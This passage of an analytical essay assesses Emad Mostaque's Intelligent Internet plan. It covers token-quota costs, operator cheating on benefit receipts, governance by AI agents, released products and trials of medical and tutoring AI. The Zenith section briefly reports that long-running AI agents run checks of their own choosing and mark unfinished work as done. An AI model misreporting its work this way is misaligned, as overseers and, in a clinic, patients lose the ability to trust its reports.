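Losing a key is another problem. Mostaque says the owner can switch to a new one, but if the ledger holds only a fingerprint of the lost key, it is hard to see how the network would distinguish the owner from a thief.

### What would a national quota cost?

The whitepaper sets no quota. As an illustration, giving 10,000 tokens a day (about 7,000 words) to each person in a country of 100 million would require a trillion tokens a day, or about 11.6 million a second.

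The "thousands" of chips per nation that Mostaque described to The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 were H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, or their equivalent. If a country had 5,000 of them, each would have to average about 2,300 tokens a second, day and night. That seems plausible for a small model if each chip answers many people at once. But demand varies over the day. If peak demand were three times the average, each chip would have to run three times as fast, or the country would need 15,000 of them.

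Newer hardware could do better. In May 2026 Mostaque demonstrated a small Llama model etched directly into silicon. It produced 16,000 tokens a second. If each chip could sustain that rate, about 720 chips would handle the average load.

Two rough estimates of the cost come out close together:

| Basis, using Mostaque's figures | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s, at $20 million a year per thousand | $1.00 |
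| DeepSeek's price, 50 cents per million tokens | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.5's price, $30 per million tokens | about $110 |

So "thousands" of chips is a reasonable estimate for basic chat with a small model. The last row shows that if state champions bought the whole baseline from a leading lab at list price, it would cost 60 times as much as it would with DeepSeek.

An agent also needs far more tokens than a chatbot. Mostaque gives the example of the coding company Cursor, which used 3 billion tokens to build a web browser of 3 million lines. At that rate, a day's quota would produce ten lines of code. He expects the same job to take about a thirtieth as many tokens within a year, but that would still be only 300 lines a day. The II-Agent's design uses extra tokens because it splits every project into at least three jobs, then has to plan and review them. Most countries could probably afford to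 give everyone a chatbot, but giving everyone a hard-working agent would cost much more.

### Could the operators cheat?

A Champion could write its own requests, answer them and collect the coins. To prevent this, Mostaque would let any Champion challenge a receipt, and the issuer would then have to disclose the data. AI auditors would rerun the test, and if they confirmed fraud, the network would destroy the reward and take part of the issuer's stake. This should work fairly well against fabricated work, but it wouldn't catch real work that nobody wanted. For example, a Champion could ask its own model a million school-level questions, answer them all correctly and pass every check.

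In the Master Plan, Mostaque calls a coin a "permanent receipt for benefit delivered", but the score for agent tasks combines speed, accuracy and efficient use of resources. These don't show, for example, whether a patient understood her diagnosis. The rules also reward the overhead of coordinating agents if a project has at least three parallel jobs, which gives operators a reason to split a simple task into three.

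Checking receipts could also conflict with privacy. The fingerprint in each receipt covers people's questions and the answers they got, and Champions in other countries sample the data behind it. If the teacher in Bangladesh asked about a lump in her breast, her agent could flag the job as private and reveal only a fingerprint. Mostaque says the auditors could still test such data for duplicates and contamination. But they couldn't judge the quality of the medical advice without seeing it, so Proof-of-Benefit would have the most trouble showing a benefit in health, which is one of his two priorities.

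### Who would be in charge?

Mostaque plans to hand over control in five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Who controls the treasury |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The founders publish the code and start a test network | Founding Champions |
| 1 | The test network opens to the public, with elected AI Guardians | Founding Champions |
| 2 | The real network starts with twelve Champions | Founding Champions |
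| 3 | A council of AI agents takes over the adjustable rules | A process on the ledger, which the council supervises |
| 4 | The network expands towards one Champion per nation | The same process |

The Guardians are AI agents with three jobs. Sentinels monitor the network and recheck receipts, Advisers publish risk reports, and Implementers hold a key that can pause the ledger in an emergency. New Guardians are elected every six months, with votes weighted by stake. The only stakes the whitepaper describes are the Champions' deposits, so the Champions would apparently elect the agents that oversee them. New Champions also need approval from a majority of Sentinels, so existing Champions could indirectly keep rivals out.

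The council would have fifteen seats, each filled by an AI agent with a team of helper agents to run simulations and check licences. A proposal would need ten votes and then the signature of human overseers, and would take effect thirty days later. Mostaque wants the votes to be deterministic, so that anyone can rerun an agent's analysis and get the same result, which is an advantage over a human committee. But fifteen agents built on the same model and given the same evidence may well all vote the same way, and he doesn't explain how they would differ. He also doesn't say who chooses the human overseers or whether they may refuse to sign.

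Citizens don't get a vote on the shared rules in any phase, although Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that "people should have a say".

A small group of Champions could also corrupt or halt the ledger. If the twelve founding Champions had equal stakes, a block would need eight signatures. Four dishonest Champions could sign two conflicting blocks, which might spend the same coins twice. If a network fault split the other eight evenly between the blocks, each would get eight signatures and pass. The ledger would halt if five Champions were absent, because the other seven couldn't approve a block.

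Mostaque is inconsistent about this case. In one place he assumes the ledger is safe if at least two-thirds of the stake is honest, and in another he requires the dishonest or absent share to be less than a third. Four dishonest Champions out of twelve would satisfy only the first condition. Requiring nine signatures would raise the number of Champions that had to cheat to six, but four absences would then halt the ledger. Champions that double-signed would lose their licence and part of their stake. But they would be national operators, and a few governments acting together could order theirs to go offline.

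Adding more Champions would spread the power but strain the network. Every Champion needs a direct, high-bandwidth link to every other, over three separate physical routes. Twelve Champions need 66 links, while a network with one Champion for each of about 195 countries would need nearly 19,000.

Mostaque also leaves many of the numbers for later:

- the size of a Champion's stake, and how much of it cheating would cost
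- the passing score for each kind of work
- the number of Champions that must sample the data behind a receipt
- the daily quota
- the reserve behind each country's Culture Credits
- the treasury's share of new coins, and how many of those it destroys

Early designs normally leave some of these questions open, but the quota is the plan's main promise to people. The whitepaper also gives no date or condition for moving to phase 3, so the founding Champions could control the treasury indefinitely.

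### Paying with taxes instead

Mostaque's plan ends with public funding. He told The Cognitive Revolution in September 2025 that Champions would mine coins "until the government catches up, and then the government funds everything". He expected governments to take several years to get organised.

Some have moved faster than that. Earlier the same month, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre had released Apertus, a language model with open weights and open training data. Mostaque uses India as his example of a country that should choose what its AI teaches. India launched the Chariot-1 models under the IndiaAI Mission in November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

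Countries can share the cost, too. Martin Tisné argues in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (Grand Continent, 2026) that only the US and China can hope to control every part of their AI, from chips to applications. He says other countries should therefore build a common open system and adapt it to local needs. He cites Current AI, a partnership of governments, philanthropists, companies and developers that began at the Paris AI summit in 2025. He also warns that open-source work is badly underfunded and that volunteers maintain much of what it depends on.

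After a public model is trained, somebody still has to pay for the computers that answer people's questions. At a dollar or two per person per year, most governments could cover basic use from an ordinary budget, and voters could remove the people who ran it badly. Politicians could also cut the budget or use the AI to push their own views, which is why Mostaque doesn't want a government to control it. But income from a coin could collapse faster than any government budget. The coin might be most useful in the poorest countries, where even a few dollars per person is a lot of public money and foreign buyers of the coin could cover costs that local taxpayers can't afford.

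## What has been built, and would it help patients and pupils?

Intelligent Internet has released a medical model, an AI assistant, several datasets and some research tools that anyone can download. It has released nothing for schools, and as of May 2026 it had announced no coin, test network or National Champion. The software depends heavily on other companies' models, some of them closed. Nobody seems to have tested it on patients or pupils. Trials of other AI suggest that it can help a clinician or a well-supervised class, but that giving people a chatbot to use on their own often does little good.

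### Released and announced

| Product | What it is | State |
|---|---|---|
| II-Thought | About 340,000 reasoning problems for training models | Out since the first half of 2025 |
| II-Medical | A small model for medical questions | Out since 2025, with newer versions that July |
| II-Agent | The assistant | First version May 2025, open beta October 2025, V1 by April 2026 |
| Common Ground | Software for running teams of agents | Out since July 2025 |
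| II-Search | Two small models for web research | Out since summer 2025 |
| II-Commons | Searchable collections of research papers | Out since 2025, with a hosted version from December |
| SAGE | A policy tool for governments | Announced October 2025 |
| Education tools | Tutors for children | No product by May 2026 |
| Foundation Coin and its network | The funding system | No launch by May 2026 |

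II-Commons is the closest match so far to the open datasets in step 4 of the Master Plan. It covers physics and computer science preprints and, more usefully for health, PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Intelligent Internet's *Hosted II-Commons Beta* (2025) offers free searches to anyone who registers, though the company may charge a small fee later. II-Commons is a research index, not a collection of the cleaned-up national textbooks that Mostaque described in 2024, and the company hasn't announced such a collection for any country.

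Common Ground is also narrower than the worldwide protocol that step 3 calls for. The software released in July 2025 helps a team of agents work on one problem while a person watches their reasoning. It could grow into a wider protocol, but it has no national networks to connect yet.

The FII Institute (2025), a non-profit foundation that runs an investment conference in Riyadh, announced SAGE on 28 October 2025 as a platform on which governments could simulate a policy's social and economic effects before adopting it. The announcement credits "global AI experts" without naming Intelligent Internet, but Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Beta Now Open* reports that Mostaque presented SAGE at the conference that day with Peter Diamandis, an FII board member. The institute promised an early version at the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November and a full launch at its tenth conference, which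 Fortune (2026) dated 26–29 October 2026. Mostaque had promised an open-source release by September. There seems to be no public report of any of these releases, though governments may be testing SAGE privately.

### What II-Medical can do

II-Medical-8B has 8 billion parameters, which makes it small enough for a good laptop. The company made it by further training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-8B*, the documentation published with the model, describes two stages:

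1. The model learned to imitate about 555,000 worked answers, mostly to medical questions, going through the whole set eight times.
2. It then practised on hard reasoning problems. For each problem it wrote 16 answers, and a reinforcement learning method called DAPO adjusted it towards the ones that scored well.

The finished model averaged 70.49% on ten sets of medical questions. (The ten scores in the documentation average 70.43%.) HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model nine times its size, averaged 71.13%, so this was a very good result for a small model in 2025. The second stage added only about 1.5 percentage points. The comparison leaves out the most informative model, Qwen3-8B itself, so it doesn't show how much of the ability was there before Intelligent Internet's training.

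II-Medical's scores also varied widely around the average. It scored about 88% on MedQA, which uses questions in the style of US licensing exams, and 25% on MedXpertQA, a much harder set. About 193,000 of its practice questions came from MedQA and a similar Indian collection, MedMCQA, both of which are among the ten tests. The company took the normal precaution of removing practice questions that closely matched test questions, but the model had still practised a great deal on similar ones.

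HealthBench, which OpenAI built from realistic health conversations, comes closer to real use. It grades each reply against criteria that doctors wrote. II-Medical scored 40%, which Intelligent Internet compares to OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5. Those were strong models at the time, but much better ones have since replaced them. Intelligent Internet says it put the July 2025 versions, one of which has 32 billion parameters, through another round of reinforcement learning to make their answers more cautious.

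In the original model's documentation, Intelligent Internet warns that medical knowledge needs regular updates, that the data may contain biases, and that the model is "not suitable for medical use". Developers often add such warnings to research models, and it's responsible to do so. But by the company's own account, its main health product is not ready for patients.

### Holding the products to Mostaque's standard

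Mostaque wants medical AI to have open training data, and in 2024 he complained that Qwen's developers would never publish theirs. Intelligent Internet built II-Medical on Qwen. Outsiders can inspect the data Intelligent Internet added, but not the data Alibaba used to train Qwen, which must be the source of most of the model's knowledge.

More than 80% of the added samples that the documentation lists by source are answers written by Alibaba's QwQ or DeepSeek's R1, and neither company has published its training data. The listed sources add up to about 682,000 samples, but the stated total is 555,000. Later filtering may explain the gap, but the documentation doesn't reconcile the two figures.

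For the R1 material, the company grouped questions into 50,000 clusters, had another Qwen model label the subject of ten questions from each, and kept the clusters classified as medicine or biology. This is a sensible way to sort a huge collection by subject, but it doesn't check whether the answers are right, and the documentation mentions no review by doctors.

A fully open version now looks feasible if Intelligent Internet builds on Apertus, the Swiss model with open training data, instead of Qwen. That version would probably be somewhat less accurate, and it would still need a source of practice answers.

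Anyone may run or change the II-Agent code under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence. A volunteer added support for models running on the user's own machine, according to Intelligent Internet's release notes. But an assistant like this is mostly instructions and tools for a model to use, and the hosted version has relied on closed models. *II-Agent Chat* launched with Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Intelligent Internet had already added OpenAI's Codex agent for heavy coding. The hosted II-Commons runs on Gemini 3. Intelligent Internet promised "No black boxes" in its V1 announcement, but every image and video model named there is a closed one from Google or OpenAI.

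This also makes II-Agent's scores hard to interpret, because they measure the assistant and the model behind it together. On its product page, *Augmented Intelligence*, Intelligent Internet reports that the assistant scored 75.57% on GAIA, a test of research questions that require browsing and other tools, and claims that it topped the rankings. That result dates from 2025, and by June 2026 the best entries listed by Steel.dev had reached about 92%, most of them by combining several leading closed models. One entry above 90% used an Nvidia model with only 8 billion parameters to decide which tool or larger model should handle each job.

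Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent V1 is Here* reports 61.8% on Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 45.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. It doesn't name the model used for either score. Someone who wants a sovereign assistant can't tell from these scores how well II-Agent works with an open model on their own computer.

The whitepaper's answer is that users may call closed services with their own key, a code that charges the usage to their account. This helps people who already pay for AI, since they can switch providers without changing assistants. It doesn't help people who can't afford an account, and the provider can still cut users off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The answer also doesn't cover the hosted services, where Intelligent Internet chose the closed models itself.

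Using closed models is defensible, because such a small company can't train a frontier model and has to start somewhere. An open assistant that runs on closed models today could run on open ones later. However, the October 2025 announcement called this service "part of our Sovereign AI stack" when sovereignty was still a goal.

### Films, physics and long-running agents

The company's releases in spring 2026 had little to do with medicine or teaching. Factory makes short films, and II-Agent V1 can produce an illustrated storybook from a single prompt. A teacher might well use the storybook feature, but it doesn't tutor pupils.

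Intelligent Internet's *Introducing Logos* presents a system in which people and AI reason together from first principles. Its first result is that Einstein needed only one postulate for special relativity, not two. Physicists have known since Vladimir Ignatowski's work in 1910 that most of the theory follows from the principle of relativity, with some assumptions about space and time, so it is unclear how much of this is new. A second paper argues that the cosmological constant, which describes the expansion of the universe, must be positive. The company says that the same kind of reasoning will help people deal with situations nobody has faced before. Perhaps it will, but the company hasn't reported a medical or educational result from Logos.

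Zenith, a system for managing agents on long jobs, is the strongest candidate to serve the plan. Agents often build something plausible, run checks of their own choosing and stop with important parts missing. Intelligent Internet compared five ways of managing them on eight tasks, such as building a browser game and reproducing a research paper. The simplest remedy, called RALPH, has an agent compare the work with the original request in each new session and try to close the gap. RALPH beat a single session on every task. Writing a fixed plan in advance did worse than RALPH on every task from an outside benchmark, because the plan went out of date and the agents marked their own work as finished. Zenith lets a managing agent change the plan, create new workers and testers, and decide when to stop.

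Zenith produced the best result on five tasks and RALPH on the other three, and Zenith cost less than half as much per task. Eight tasks is a small sample, and a system's best run may be partly luck. Still, running agents more cheaply matters a lot for a plan that would give one to everybody. Independent checking would also matter in a clinic, where an agent that wrongly reports a job as done could hurt somebody. But none of the eight tasks involved health or education. They all ran on closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the company had promised to make Zenith open source but had not yet done so.

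### Would it help patients?

None of the trials below used Intelligent Internet's models. They test the assumption behind its plan, that people who get access to capable AI will be better off.

The most relevant health trial had discouraging results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some people used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

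The models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, which was worse than the control group. These users chose the right level of care less than 45% of the time, about as often as the control group. They left out important symptoms, and the chatbots gave them a mix of good and bad suggestions that they couldn't tell apart.

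So the models had the knowledge, but it got lost in their conversations with people. Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict how well people would do with a model's help, and neither did tests with simulated patients. II-Medical's 70% is a score of that kind, so we can infer very little from it about what would happen if Mostaque gave the model to the public.

The trial used models from 2024 and imaginary patients. Newer models may be better at asking about symptoms people forget to mention. The trial also didn't test what Mostaque most wants AI to do for cancer patients, which is to explain the diagnosis they already have and keep them company. That seems easier for a chatbot than working out what is wrong, but it would still need testing.

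Results were better when a health worker used the AI. Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Their system, built on GPT-4o, read the clinician's notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal based on how serious any problem looked. The study compared clinicians with and without the system across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

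It is less clear that the system helped patients get better. In follow-up, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. Besides switching the system on, Penda fitted the warnings into the clinicians' routine and coached them to act on the red ones.

The two studies give some support to Mostaque's 2024 claim about "good enough" models, because a model from that year reduced errors when a trained person used it to follow established practice. They also suggest that building a medical model for every citizen is the harder route. A version of II-Medical for nurses and clinical officers would probably do more good, sooner. Hospitals could provide it under his plan for them to run their own clusters, but they would need staff and training as well as computers.

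### Would it help pupils?

Mostaque's case for AI tutors relies on Bloom's "two sigma" effect. Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of two would lift a pupil from the middle of the class above about 98% of the others. Bloom took the figure from small experiments by two of his doctoral students in the early 1980s. The tutored pupils also took extra tests and went back over whatever they got wrong, so their gains didn't come from tutoring alone.

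Later reviews found much smaller effects. In *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011), Kurt VanLehn put the effect of human tutors at 0.79 standard deviations. In *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations across 96 randomized trials, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 64% of it. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (2024), Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken reviewed 265 trials and found that the effects in those that most resembled large programmes in American schools were only a third to a half as big as the overall average.

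Mostaque doesn't need the two-sigma claim and should drop it. An effect of 0.37 is large by the standards of education, and a cheap tutor that achieved even half of that for every child would be worth having. VanLehn's review also includes a more useful result for him: software that checked each step of a pupil's work had an effect of 0.76, almost the same as a human tutor. That software was built for particular subjects and took a lot of work to write, so the result may not carry over to a general assistant.

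The best evidence for AI tutoring in a poor country comes from Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, reports a randomized trial of an after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4. After six weeks, their English scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher than those of pupils who weren't offered the programme. The researchers put the overall gain at one and a half to two years of normal schooling, a figure that is high partly because pupils there learn so little in a normal year.

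This is impressive for six weeks. But teachers in the room guided the pupils, and the comparison group had no extra lessons, so an extra English class without AI would probably have produced some of the gain. Girls and pupils who were already doing well gained the most, so a free tutor could raise everyone's results and still widen the gap between strong and weak pupils.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 secondary pupils in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, a tutoring version, or just their books and notes. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48%, but many pupils simply asked it for the answers. When the researchers took it away and set an exam, the pupils who had used it did 17% worse than those who had practised with only books and notes.

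The tutoring version had solutions and hints from teachers, and instructions not to give the answer away. It raised practice scores by 127% but neither raised nor lowered exam scores.

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics teaching company, reported a better result from a newer trial in Britain in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Human tutors checked every message that the AI drafted for 165 pupils in five schools, and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. Pupils who had this help solved 66% of the first problems on their next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The study was small and Google was testing its own model. Still, a tutor who mostly approves drafts could presumably help many more children than one who writes every message.

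The Turkish result raises a particular problem for universal basic AI. The tutoring version avoided the harm partly because it didn't give pupils the answers, and they couldn't change that. Mostaque wants each child to own and command an agent whose code is open for anyone to alter. A fourteen-year-old could tell such an agent to do their homework. To prevent this, a parent or school would presumably need the power to overrule the child, who then wouldn't really be in command of the agent.
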